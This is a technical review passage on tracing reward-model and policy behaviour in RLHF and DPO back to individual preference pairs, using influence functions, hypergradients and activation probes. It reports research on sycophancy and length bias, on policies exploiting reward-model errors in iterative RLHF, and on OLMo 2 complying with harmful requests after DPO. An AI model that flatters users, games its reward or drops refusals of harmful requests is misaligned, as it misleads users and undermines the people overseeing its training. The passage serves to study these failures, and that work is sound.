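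Sycophancy is harder than length to detect with a simple count, so the sycophancy result is more impressive. Influence scores also detected more of the biased pairs than GPT-4o at the same rate of false alarms, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and it was only asked to choose the more helpful response after seeing three examples. A current model given an explicit description of the bias might do much better.

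When Min and colleagues switched to a validation set containing only pairs in which people had preferred the longer response, the AUC for length fell from about 0.80 to 0.20, so the new scores tended to rank the planted errors as the most helpful pairs. People had chosen the labels in both validation sets, but the sets differed in whether the preferred response was the longer one. The method therefore finds pairs that push the reward model away from the chosen validation set, whether or not their labels are wrong, and whoever chooses the set has to know which bias to look for.

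The validation set can be small, since detection levelled off at about 50 pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy. But it has to resemble the training data. The AUC for length dropped to 0.62 with 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset with more varied prompts and responses from a newer model.

Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original human labels. Four annotators, two of them authors of the study, judged response pairs without seeing the labels:

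| Pairs judged | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 flagged for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| 100 flagged for sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

This is the most convincing result in the study, because the errors were already in the data. The enrichment is much stronger for length than for sycophancy, where the annotators also disagreed with a third of the randomly chosen labels. Some of the false alarms in the experiment with planted errors may also have been real errors of this kind.

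In a further experiment, Min and colleagues used a validation set to correct how a labeller scored responses. They simulated an expert, Alice, and a non-expert, Bob, who each scored responses by a weighted sum of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Bob labelled 8,218 pairs from HelpSteer2 and Alice only 432, which served as the validation set. After fitting a reward model to Bob's labels, they calculated the influence of each of his pairs on the loss for Alice's pairs. They then split Bob's pairs at the median influence, fitted a linear classifier to separate the helpful half from the harmful half, and used the classifier's weights as Bob's new scoring weights.

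Averaged over five starting points, Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8% from about 73%, while the accuracy of the reward model rose by only 2.2%. Using activation distances in place of influence scores made Bob worse. The task favoured the method, though, because Alice and Bob agreed on all four component scores and differed only in the weights. Alice always counted verbosity against a response while Bob counted it in favour, so much of what Bob had to learn was again about length. Min and colleagues acknowledge that real labellers may disagree about whether a response is correct.

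### Changing the data and refitting the reward model

Detecting a reversed label is not the same as predicting its effect. To test the effect, Min and colleagues reversed the labels of the most suspect pairs and trained the reward model again. The table gives its accuracy in the length experiment. The last column combines the two validation sets in proportion to their size:

| Training labels | People preferred the shorter response | People preferred the longer response | Combined |
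|---|---|---|---|
| With planted length bias | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| After reversing the most suspect 9.84% | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Original human labels | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |

The change is in the predicted direction, but all three reward models do slightly worse than chance overall, and the model trained to favour length does worse where people preferred the longer response, the reverse of what one would expect. It is hard to draw conclusions about a working reward model from these figures. The sycophancy results are more convincing. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 71.9% on the less sycophantic set and fell from 74.0% to 68.0% on the opposite one. Both experiments measured the improvement on the same pairs used to calculate the scores, and neither compared it with the effect of reversing the same number of labels at random.

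Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, ran a cleaner test on a smaller problem, asking whether removing the worst pairs from preference data would improve a reward model. They cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of such data is noisy. They used Llama-3.2-1B and about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. To save computation, they left out the original posts, so the reward model judged each summary without its source. They calculated each training pair's influence on 100 random validation pairs, removed the training pairs with the most harmful scores, retrained from the original checkpoint and measured accuracy on 1,000 other pairs. For comparison, they also removed pairs at random.

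The largest gain was 1.5%, after removing 10% of the data. It was not statistically significant compared with training on all the data, which is unsurprising because, with 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy between 50% and 70% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Removing 10% by influence did beat removing 10% at random, and removing 15% of the data did not make the reward model less accurate. So the influence scores may well have identified pairs the model didn't need, but the evidence that those pairs were harmful is weak.

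Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also tried gradient similarity, which leaves out H⁻¹. It was no better than random selection at finding harmful pairs, but better than influence functions at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of pairs it ranked as most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence left it at about 56%.

They suggest that harmful pairs lie in directions of high curvature, where H⁻¹ matters, and helpful pairs in flatter ones. Another explanation is that the test removes a large group at once. Influence functions give a low score to a pair that has many near-duplicates, since deleting it alone would change little. Gradient similarity gives all the duplicates a high score, so removing the top-scoring 30% of pairs could delete all of them. If so, gradient similarity would be the better guide to large deletions, even if influence functions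 were more accurate for single pairs.

The most thorough retraining test uses a measure related to the influence function. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) samples many settings of the weights close to those of the trained reward model and records the loss on a benchmark and on every training pair for each setting. If a pair's loss tends to rise and fall with the benchmark loss, giving that pair more weight in training should lower the benchmark loss. The covariance of the two losses is proportional to the influence formula near an ordinary minimum, but calculating it does not require inverting a Hessian.

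Wang and colleagues applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters, trained on 74,508 preference pairs. Their benchmark, RM-Bench, has an Easy set in which the better response is also longer or more elaborately formatted, and a Hard set in which the worse response is. These work like the opposing validation sets of Min and colleagues, except that Wang and colleagues used them together. They calculated which weights on the training pairs would raise the loss on the Easy set and lower it on the Hard set, and then retrained the model with those weights. Over five seeds, accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on the Hard set and fell by 14.0 on the Easy set. The reward model relied less on style, as intended, but its overall accuracy was nearly unchanged.

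As a side effect, the method lowered accuracy by 44 points on Easy pairs about harmless requests that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues found 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, apparently because they looked like examples of length bias. To test whether this explained the fall in accuracy, they restored the pairs' weight to 1 and retrained. The fall shrank to 13 points, and the gain on the Hard set remained. This is direct evidence that an identifiable group of preference pairs caused a specific change in a reward model.

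The weights also worked for other reward models without recalculation. They raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a smaller model of the same family and by 13.6 in a larger one, but by only 2.8 in a Llama model. Within a family, the scores seem to reflect the data and not just one network. However, the calculation took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, and the changes in weight were far too large for a first-order formula to be reliable. Wang and colleagues use the formula to guide the direction of the change and tune its size by trial. They also used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the result.

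### The missing policy runs

Neither Min and colleagues nor Fein and Aranguiz-Dias trained a policy. Wang and colleagues report only accuracies on reward-model benchmarks. Li and colleagues trained policies but did not retrain any on altered comparisons. These studies give fairly good evidence that changes in a reward model can be traced to preference pairs, at least for groups of pairs and for a bias specified in advance. They do not show whether correcting those pairs would change what a chatbot writes.

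The detection results are one reason for caution, since the AUC for length fell from 0.80 to 0.62 when the validation pairs came from a different dataset. During reinforcement learning the policy also moves away from the responses in the preference data, and *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the comparisons don't fully determine the reward outside their coverage. A score calculated on validation pairs may therefore be a poor guide to how the reward model treats later rollouts. The test pairs of Li and colleagues are better in this respect because they come from the policy.

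A direct test would be fairly simple with the data that has planted biases. One could fit three reward models to it: one with the biased labels unchanged, one with the most suspect labels reversed, and one with the same number reversed at random. One could then use each reward model to train several policies from the same reference policy with different seeds, and compare how long or how sycophantic their responses are. Because the experiment changes hundreds of labels together, it should need far fewer runs than measuring Δ(z) for a single pair.

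## Carrying the effect through the reward model and the policy

Influence scores for the reward model leave out one factor in the chain rule, dθ̂/dφ, which is how the trained policy responds to a change in the reward model. Researchers have worked out this factor for other purposes, such as designing rewards for simulated robots. It could also be used for attribution, because reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a closed-form optimum. One can differentiate that optimum, multiply by the preference pair's effect on the reward model, and estimate Δ(z) without retraining either network.

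### From a pair to a change in behaviour

Step 1 is the standard influence formula for the reward model, with the score of one response as the measured quantity:

δr(y) = −∇r(x,y) · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

This is the change in the response's score for each unit of extra weight on z. It is defined for any response, including those outside the preference data.

Step 2 replaces the trained policy with the ideal one, π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). Rewriting the objective in terms of π* shows why this policy is the best:

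(expected reward) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

Step 3 differentiates π*. Its logarithm is log π_ref + r/β − log Z, and the derivative of log Z is the average of δr/β over the policy's responses. So

δ log π*(y|x) = (δr(y) − average δr) / β

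A response becomes more probable if the pair raises its score by more than the average. Multiplying by g and averaging over the policy's responses gives the effect on behaviour:

δE[g] = (1/β) · Cov(g, δr)

The covariance is over the trained policy's own responses to one prompt. Averaging it over the test prompts and multiplying by −1/n gives the estimate of Δ(z). If g is 1 for responses that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest, the formula becomes

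δE[g] = (p(1 − p)/β) · (average δr with the behaviour − average δr without it)

where p is the behaviour's current rate. In the ten-pair example, p is 69% and β is 0.5, so a rise of 0.25 in the reward for agreeing gives the 10.7 percentage points already calculated.

Min and colleagues published step 1, though they measured the effect on the loss on validation pairs, and Rafailov and colleagues published step 2. Step 3 is closely related to published results. In *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025) derived how the optimal policy changes with the reward's weights when a task takes several actions. Their formula reduces to step 3 if a whole response counts as one action. They reward randomness instead of penalising distance from a reference policy, but adding β · log π_ref to the reward converts their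 problem into this one and leaves the derivative unchanged. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves the special case in which every reward grows by the same factor. Nobody appears to have published all three steps as one attribution method for language models. The combined formula is derived from published parts, and no experiment has tested it.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and β is 0.5:

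| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Trained probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the user | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.687 |
| Agrees with the false claim | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.276 |
| Vague | 0.2 | 0 | 0.037 |

The trained probabilities come from step 2. For the agreeing response, 0.3 × e^1.6 is 1.486, and dividing by the total for all three responses, 5.380, gives 0.276. The next table shows four preference pairs that shift the rewards in different ways, with the change in the agreement rate in percentage points:

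| Pair | Shift for correcting, agreeing, vague | Predicted change in agreement | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.05, +0.10, 0 | +5.9 | +6.3 |
| B | +0.10, +0.10, +0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0, 0, +0.30 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| D | +0.15, +0.10, 0 | −1.7 | −1.7 |

For pair A, the average shift over the policy's responses is −0.0067. The shift for the agreeing response is 0.1067 above that average. Multiplying this difference by the response's probability of 0.276 and dividing by β gives 0.059.

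Ranking the pairs by their largest reward change would put C first, although C barely affects agreement. The policy almost never gives the vague response, so even a large increase in its reward takes little probability from the other responses. A score based only on the agreeing response's reward would rank A, B and D equally, because each raises that reward by 0.10. But A makes agreement more common, B has no effect on it and D makes it rarer.

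### Estimating the covariance from samples

A real policy has too many possible responses to list, but researchers can sample them. They would draw several responses to each test prompt, measure g for each, and subtract the average g for that prompt. They would then weight the reward model's gradients by these centred values and average the results. That average, divided by β, is the gradient of behaviour with respect to the reward model's weights. It replaces ∇f in the ordinary influence formula.

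Attribution on the reward model alone is therefore correct for an ideal policy, provided that f is the average of (g − average g) · r/β over the policy's responses, with the responses and their g values held fixed. This does not require the policy's Hessian. With 16 responses to each of 100 test prompts, the extra work is 1,600 reward gradients per behaviour. The influence scores of Min and colleagues already required gradients for 15,000 training pairs.

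The covariance also equals half the average of (g(y) − g(y′)) · (δr(y) − δr(y′)) over independent pairs of responses y and y′ from the policy. Therefore, only differences in δr between responses to the same prompt matter, and two responses with the same g contribute nothing. Li and colleagues use similar test pairs, but one response in each pair comes from the policy before training, and they do not weight the pairs by the difference in g.

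The sampling error shrinks along with the effect, which is an advantage over retraining. In the example, 100 sampled responses would give an estimate of 5.9 percentage points for the effect of pair A, with a standard error of about 0.6. If another pair shifted every reward by a thousandth as much as pair A does, both the effect and the standard error would be a thousandth as large. With retraining, the variation between seeds stays the same size however small the effect is. Effects on rare behaviours are harder to estimate, because a sample of 1,600 responses would contain only one or two cases of a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand responses.

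The same derivation covers pairs that also helped to train the reference policy. Because log π_ref appears in log π*, a change in the reference policy has an effect of Cov(g, δ log π_ref), with no division by β. The two routes add up to

δE[g] = Cov(g, δ log π_ref + δr/β)

This would handle cases where supervised fine-tuning on a preferred response increases toxicity but the reward model learned from the same pair reduces it. A smaller β gives more weight to the effect through the reward.

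### Policies that cannot follow every change in reward

The formula for π* lets each response's probability change independently, but a real policy can change probabilities only through its weights θ, which all prompts share. Implicit differentiation accounts for this, starting from dθ̂/dφ = −L_θθ⁻¹ · L_θφ, where L is the negative of the policy's objective. The cross-derivative L_θφ is minus the average of ∇_θ log π · ∇_φ r over the policy's responses. It is large for weights that control the probability of responses whose rewards are sensitive to φ.

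The policy's Hessian L_θθ is more complicated, because changing θ changes both the probabilities and the responses over which one averages. It simplifies at an exact optimum. Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the policy's weights can represent the ideal policy and training has reached it, the Hessian equals the regularisation strength times the Fisher matrix F. The Fisher matrix is the average product of s = ∇_θ log π with itself. The other terms in the Hessian are multiples of r − β · log(π/π_ref), which has the same value for every response at the optimum, so they cancel. Their proof concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations, but the same calculation works with a KL penalty. With this Hessian, the effect of z on behaviour is

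δE[g] = (1/β) · E[g · s] · F⁻¹ · E[s · δr]

The product F⁻¹ · E[s · δr] is the change in the policy's weights whose effect on log π best fits the reward shift δr in a least-squares regression. If the weights can express any change in the probabilities, the regression fits δr perfectly apart from its average, and the expression reduces to (1/β) · Cov(g, δr).

Suppose, for instance, that the policy in the three-response example has a single weight, which can only make vague responses more or less likely. Correcting and agreeing then keep their reference ratio of 5 to 3, and the policy agrees 36% of the time after training. Pair A raises agreement by about 0.02 percentage points instead of 5.9, because the weight cannot make agreeing more likely relative to correcting.

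Language models have enough weights to tell such responses apart on the prompts they train on, so the larger concern is prompts they did not train on. In the implicit formula, F and E[s · δr] are averages over the reinforcement learning prompts, and E[g · s] is an average over the test prompts. A pair that changes rewards on one set of prompts can therefore change behaviour on another through the shared weights. The covariance formula omits this effect because it assumes that the policy responds to each test prompt as if it had trained on that prompt.

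*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) bounds the error from applying the ideal policy's formula to a limited policy. The bound grows with the difference between the two policies' log-probabilities and with the difference in how those log-probabilities respond to the reward's weights. That response is the unknown in attribution, so the bound shows where the error comes from but does not give its size.

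### Evidence from other two-stage training

The closest experimental evidence comes from networks trained on one task and then another. Chen and colleagues removed pretraining examples one at a time, repeated both stages of training, and compared the change in the final loss with the change their formula predicted. With the pretrained layers frozen during fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.62 on small photographs and 0.47 on handwritten digits. When fine-tuning changed those layers too, the correlation on the photographs fell to 0.40. They cite a correlation of about 0.8 for influence functions on a single network.

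The inverse Hessians contributed much of the accuracy. Replacing them all with identity matrices cut the correlation on the digits from 0.47 to 0.17. But the practical gain was tiny. Removing the 10% of pretraining photographs with the most harmful scores raised accuracy on the final task from 58.15% to 58.36%, while removing 10% at random lowered it to 58.08%.

When fine-tuning changes all the weights, pretraining affects the result only through the starting weights, and there is no exact formula for its influence. Chen and colleagues added a small penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights and differentiated the optimum of this modified loss. This is an approximation, because the network was not trained with that penalty. The KL penalty in RLHF plays a similar role, but the policy is actually trained with it.

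*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* uses the same device for whole language models. In two pairs of models, fine-tuning had moved the weights by at most 8% of their overall size, which makes the penalty plausible. The method was then tested on finding the sentences behind the factual answers of BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned model with 560 million weights. The two-stage formula found the right sentences more often than a one-stage formula, but only with very little damping. With more damping, both formulas did about as well as plain products of gradients. A two-stage method needs a damping value for each Hessian, and these results show that the choice can determine whether the second stage improves the results.

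That test measured retrieval, and finding a sentence that states a fact is different from predicting what happens without it. For example, a larger model wrongly answered that fortune cookies come from China. The Wikipedia article with the highest influence score says that they are not a Chinese tradition and that a similar cookie existed in 19th-century Kyoto. The article is clearly relevant, but it is hard to see how it would have taught the model the wrong answer.

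The computation is heavy but feasible. For a common transformer design, the EK-FAC data take up 3 times as much space as the weights in the attention layers and 5.25 times as much as those in the feed-forward layers. A two-stage calculation for RLHF would need these data for both the reward model and the policy. None of these experiments involved reinforcement learning, so they do not show whether the formulas would work when the policy generates its own training data.

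### Differentiating through reinforcement learning

Work on reward design does involve reinforcement learning, and treats the task as a bilevel problem. The inner level trains a policy on a reward, and the outer level adjusts the reward so that the trained policy meets some goal. The derivative of that goal with respect to the reward's weights is called a hypergradient. The goal depends on those weights through the trained policy, so the hypergradient contains dθ̂/dφ. If the goal is a behaviour measure, the hypergradient is the gradient required for attribution, and multiplying it by −H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z) gives the pair's influence.

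*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to learning from preferences. In its setting, people compare behaviour that the current policy produces, so changing the reward also changes the data used to fit it. Its hypergradient accounts for this using the same cross-derivative as above and the inverse of the policy's Hessian. With simulated teachers instead of people, the method needed up to 63% fewer samples. This shows that the derivative helps improve a reward, but not that it predicts the effect of one comparison.

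The derivation also makes the strong assumptions that the best policy is unique and the Hessian is invertible. The theory assumes exact second derivatives, but in practice these can only be estimated from samples. PARL has no KL penalty, so the weights of a softmax policy would usually have to grow without bound to reach the best policy. Yang and colleagues object that reinforcement learning does not satisfy the uniform condition on gradients that PARL assumes. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection.

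Later methods mostly try to avoid the policy's Hessian:

| Method | How it obtains the policy's response to the reward | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Implicit differentiation with the full Hessian | Simulated robots |
| Yang and colleagues | Derivative of the ideal policy | Atari games and simulated robots |
| Zeng and colleagues | Penalty method using only first derivatives | A grid world and a small language model writing happy tweets |
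| Sevriukov and colleagues | Implicit differentiation with a compressed Fisher matrix | Balancing a pole and a linear control problem |

In Saxena and colleagues' version, the hypergradient contains an average of the outer loss multiplied by the centred gradient of the reward, divided by the regularisation strength. For a single action, this average is the covariance formula with the outer loss in place of g.

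The penalty method suggests a simple way to do attribution. One trains a second policy with a small bonus s added to the reward of every response that shows the behaviour, then divides the resulting change in the average δr by s. This works because, at the optimum, the effect of δr on the behaviour and the effect of the bonus on the average δr are equal, since both are mixed derivatives of the same function. In the worked example, a bonus of 0.1 for agreeing raises the average δr of pair A from −0.0067 to −0.0006. Dividing the difference by 0.1 gives 0.061, close to the 0.059 from the covariance.

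This method also works for policies with limited weights, as long as both policies have reached an optimum. It takes one additional policy per behaviour instead of one per preference pair, because the same two policies can be used for every pair. Its weakness is variation between runs. If two policies trained with different seeds already behave differently, as Nautiyal's did, the bonus has to be large enough for its effect to exceed that difference, but a large bonus makes the derivative less accurate.

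Regularisation helps all these methods. Zeng and colleagues prove that the number of samples their method needs to reach an error of ε grows as roughly 1/ε³ with a fixed amount of regularisation, and as 1/ε¹⁰ without it. This suggests that hypergradients would be hardest to estimate for the reasoning models whose developers turn off the KL penalty.

### Runs that stop before the optimum

All the formulas so far assume that training reached an optimum, but developers often stop earlier. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy learns slowly when the reward model gives its responses very similar scores, so training in that case may end far from the optimum.

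Unrolled differentiation avoids the assumption by following the run itself. Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, distinguish it from implicit differentiation, which they use to learn reward functions from data. Suppose that each update has the form θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η · u(θ_t, φ), where u is the direction that the algorithm derives from the rewards. Write D_t for dθ_t/dφ, the sensitivity of the policy's weights to the reward model after t updates. Differentiating the update gives

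D_{t+1} = D_t + η · (∂u/∂θ · D_t + ∂u/∂φ)

D_0 is zero because every run starts from the same reference policy. The term ∂u/∂φ is the direct effect of a changed reward on the current update. The term ∂u/∂θ · D_t carries forward the effect of earlier changes, since each update depends on the policy's current weights. After the last step, D_T takes the place of dθ̂/dφ. Researchers often call the derivative of a final outcome with respect to a training choice a metagradient. In practice, working backwards from the behaviour takes less computation, because one pass gives the behaviour's sensitivity to all of the reward model's weights.

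The recursion has an exact solution for one idealised algorithm, which has no KL penalty and at each update multiplies every response's probability by exp(η · r), then rescales the total to 1. After T updates the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(ηT · r), so the effect of a pair is ηT · Cov(g, δr). This is the covariance formula with 1/(ηT) in place of β, and it holds for any T. With η = 0.01, 200 updates give the same policy as a KL penalty of β = 0.5, and 100 updates the same as β = 1.

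Stopping early can shrink some effects and enlarge others. In the worked example, stopping after 100 updates instead of 200 reduces the effect of pair A from 5.9 to 3.0 percentage points, but the effect of pair C grows from −0.6 to −0.8 because the policy still gives the vague response 9% of the time. The relative importance of preference pairs can therefore depend on when training stopped. When each response has its own weight, an ordinary gradient step changes that weight in proportion to the response's current probability, so the weights of rare responses change slowly and no single value of β describes the whole run.

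Unrolling requires the policy's weights and the optimiser's state from every update, or enough checkpoints to recompute them. It also requires a product with second derivatives at each step. If small changes in θ grow from one update to the next, D_t grows exponentially, and the derivative is then accurate only for changes too small to matter.

Rollouts also make ∂u/∂θ harder to compute. The direction u is an average over sampled responses, and changing θ changes the probabilities of those responses, so the derivative has to include that effect. One can estimate it from the recorded rollouts by weighting them with ∇_θ log π, but the noise accumulates over the run. A calculation that omits the effect treats the recorded text as if it didn't depend on θ. PPO's clipping and value network add further terms to the derivative.

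SOURCE, which Juhan Bae and others introduced in 2024, is a compromise between the two approaches. It divides training into segments and treats the average gradients and curvature as constant within each one, so it doesn't have to differentiate every update. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* notes that SOURCE suits multi-stage training and that it outperformed influence functions on BERT and GPT-2. Those tests used fixed datasets, so applying SOURCE to RLHF would also require an assumption about how the rollouts change within a segment.

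### Flat directions and large changes

Flat directions in the reward model's loss are harmless if they do not affect the policy. One example is the constant C(x), which cancels in the covariance. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) shows that when a reward is inferred from an optimal policy's actions, changes to the reward that leave that policy optimal are flat directions of the fitting loss.

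RLHF fits the reward to comparisons, so the loss can be flat in a direction because the comparisons contain little information about it. Suppose the policy has started to produce long bulleted lists, which hardly appear in the preference data. The loss then has almost no curvature in the direction that sets the reward for lists, and the damped inverse depends largely on the damping λ. With a curvature of 0.0001, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.001 reduces the damped inverse from 5,000 to 909. With the curvature of 0.24 from the ten-pair example, the same increase changes it by less than half a percent. Because the policy now produces such lists, the covariance gives their rewards full weight and can magnify the least reliable part of the reward model's influence scores.

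Any derivative-based estimate becomes unreliable when the changes are large. If a group of pairs shifted the rewards in the worked example by +0.5, −1.0 and 0, the covariance formula would predict a fall of 59 percentage points in agreement, from a starting rate of only 28%. The exact fall is 26 points. Reweighting the policy's sampled responses by exp(δr/β) and recalculating the average of g avoids this part of the error. For an ideal policy, the result is exact for any δr, apart from sampling error, though a few responses can dominate the average when the shifts are large.

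Reweighting would also help locate the errors. Researchers could remove a group of pairs, refit the reward model, and measure the true shift in reward on responses already sampled from the policy. They could compare this shift with the predicted δr to test the reward-model step alone. They could then reweight the responses by the true shift and compare the result with newly trained policies to test the assumption that the policy is ideal.

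### Preferences collected over several rounds

If people keep comparing new responses from the policy, an early pair can affect later ones, so the calculation also needs the opposite derivative, from the policy back to the reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, derive it by combining influence functions with policy gradients:

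dφ̂/dθ = E[I(x,y) · ∇_θ log π(y|x)]

I(x,y) is the influence of one response on the reward model's weights. If a change in θ makes a response more probable, the reward model trains on it more often, and its weights shift in the direction of I(x,y). This simplified version gives each response its own loss, and the paper extends the argument to comparisons.

Gauthier and colleagues use the derivative to correct training. Ordinary RLHF ignores how the policy affects the next reward model, so a policy can exploit errors in the reward and produce data that reinforce them. Adding a penalty for this effect prevented the problem in simulations and in experiments with Llama-3.2-1B. Gauthier and colleagues used the TracIn approximation to avoid computing the inverse Hessian.

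Attribution over several rounds would alternate the two derivatives, going from the preference pair to the reward model, then to the policy, then to the next reward model. Each round adds approximation error. Gauthier and colleagues could calculate the true quality of any new response in their simulations, but with human labellers one would need a separate model of the labellers' judgements.

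## Training on the preferences directly, without a reward model

DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without rollouts, so each pair has its own term in the policy's loss and the ordinary influence formula applies again. The resulting scores describe the DPO run. If developers trained the model in question with PPO or GRPO, its training may have responded to the data differently.

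### From a reward to a loss on the policy

Rafailov and colleagues start from the closed form of the best policy and solve it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. Putting the trainable policy π_θ in place of π* then gives the loss for one pair:

ℓ_DPO(z, θ) = −log σ(m), where m = β · log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

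The quantity β · log(π_θ/π_ref) is the policy's implicit reward, and m is the margin between the two responses. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, implicit rewards can reproduce any reward function up to the constant C(x). The substitution therefore does not restrict which reward functions can be represented, as long as the policy can take any form.

The gradient of the loss is −β · σ(−m) · (∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)). A training step makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is close to 1 when the policy ranks the rejected response far above the preferred one, and close to 0 when it ranks the preferred response far above the rejected one.

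In the ten-pair example, let θ be the log-odds of agreeing. The reference policy agrees half the time, so the margin for a pair that favours agreement is βθ. The loss is lowest at βθ = ln 1.5, which again gives 69% agreement. The Hessian is 0.5² × 0.24 = 0.06 and the slope for a correcting pair is 0.3, so deleting that pair should raise θ by 0.3/(10 × 0.06) = 0.5 and the agreement rate by 10.7 percentage points. The chain rule through two networks gave the same number because, at an exact minimum, the influence formula does not depend on the model's parametrisation, and in this example DPO only rewrites the reward model's weight φ as βθ.

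DPO restores two of the formula's four conditions, a fixed dataset and one loss term per example, but it does not guarantee that training reaches a minimum. Many datasets have only one comparison per prompt, so a flexible policy can keep lowering the loss by widening the margin between the preferred and rejected responses, whatever the value of β. The result then depends on when training stops. In online DPO, the dataset is no longer fixed, because the current policy generates the responses for new comparisons.

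### Influence scores for DPO

Li and colleagues use the DPO loss in DataInf. As with PPO, their test pairs consist of the policy's responses before and after the training step, but the gradients come from the policy. Here too, they did not test the scores by retraining.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, did train on the pairs they had scored. They leave out H⁻¹, which reduces the influence of a pair to

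β · σ(−m) · ⟨v, ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)⟩

where v is the average over validation pairs of the same weighted gradient difference. With this sign convention, a high score means that the pair should help. Zhang and colleagues scored 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, for two models with 0.6 and 1 billion weights. They divided the pairs into thirds by score and continued DPO on each third separately.

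Training on the lowest-scoring third of pairs made the policy worse at ranking new pairs, as expected. Training on the highest-scoring third kept widening the average margin on new pairs, but the loss on them eventually rose because the policy was widening some margins a great deal and narrowing many others. Only the middle third improved both measures throughout. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a truncated influence function, which keeps the pairs with intermediate scores and drops those at both extremes.

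They blame the validation set, which reflects human preferences imperfectly. Omitting the inverse Hessian (H⁻¹) could also be responsible, because near-duplicates then all get high scores, and training on them alone would probably overfit.

Computing influence scores for 5,000 pairs on the larger model took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor. As a substitute, Zhang and colleagues combined the margin m with the difference in a pair's loss between the current policy and one trained on the validation set. Neither quantity needs gradients, and the calculation took 5 minutes. They used it to choose 64% of the training pairs for Llama-3.1-8B, and a language-model judge then compared the DPO-trained policies with the supervised model. On UltraFeedback prompts, the policy trained on the chosen pairs beat the supervised model 84% of the time, compared with 78% for the policy trained on all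 pairs and 75% for one trained on a random 64%. The selection therefore seems to find useful data, although this result tests a substitute for influence. On a model with 410 million weights, the exact influence scores did about as well as the substitute.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair that benefits one model may harm another. The pairs they selected for different models overlapped more within a model family than between families, but a pair left out for one model may be useless to it without being harmful. Selecting pairs by GPT-4's ratings allows a more direct comparison, because the selection does not depend on the model being trained. On Vicuna-Bench, this selection raised the win rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 74% to 80% and lowered that of Qwen3-8B from 62% to 52%. However, Vicuna-Bench has only 80 prompts, and on the larger AlpacaEval the same selection did not change Qwen3-8B's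 result. There is fairly good evidence that useful pairs differ between models, but weaker evidence that a pair that helps one model harms another.

### Tracing a lapse in refusals to its preference pairs

The most informative retraining experiment is in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. It used OLMo 2 7B, for which the nonprofit institute Ai2 has published the checkpoints before and after DPO and the 378,000 preference pairs. Before DPO, the model refused certain harmful requests. Afterwards, it still refused them when they were stated plainly, but often complied when they took a particular form. The larger OLMo 2 32B changed even more. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so it is a more realistic test than reversed labels.

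Their method replaces gradients with activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text:

1. Find prompts on which the model refused before DPO and complied afterwards. Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 candidates and kept 150.
2. Run both responses to each prompt through the pre-DPO model and average the activations of one layer over each response. Subtract the average for the refusal from that for the compliant response.
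3. Average these differences over the 150 prompts to get one vector for the behaviour, which they call a probe.
4. For every preference pair, subtract the average activations of the rejected response from those of the preferred one.
5. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between their difference vector and the probe.

Adding the probe to the pre-DPO model's activations, as a check, made the model comply more often with requests in the particular form but hardly more often with plain ones. The top-ranked preference pairs had harmful or explicit prompts, with a preferred response that complied and a rejected one that refused. In the lowest-ranked pairs it was the other way round.

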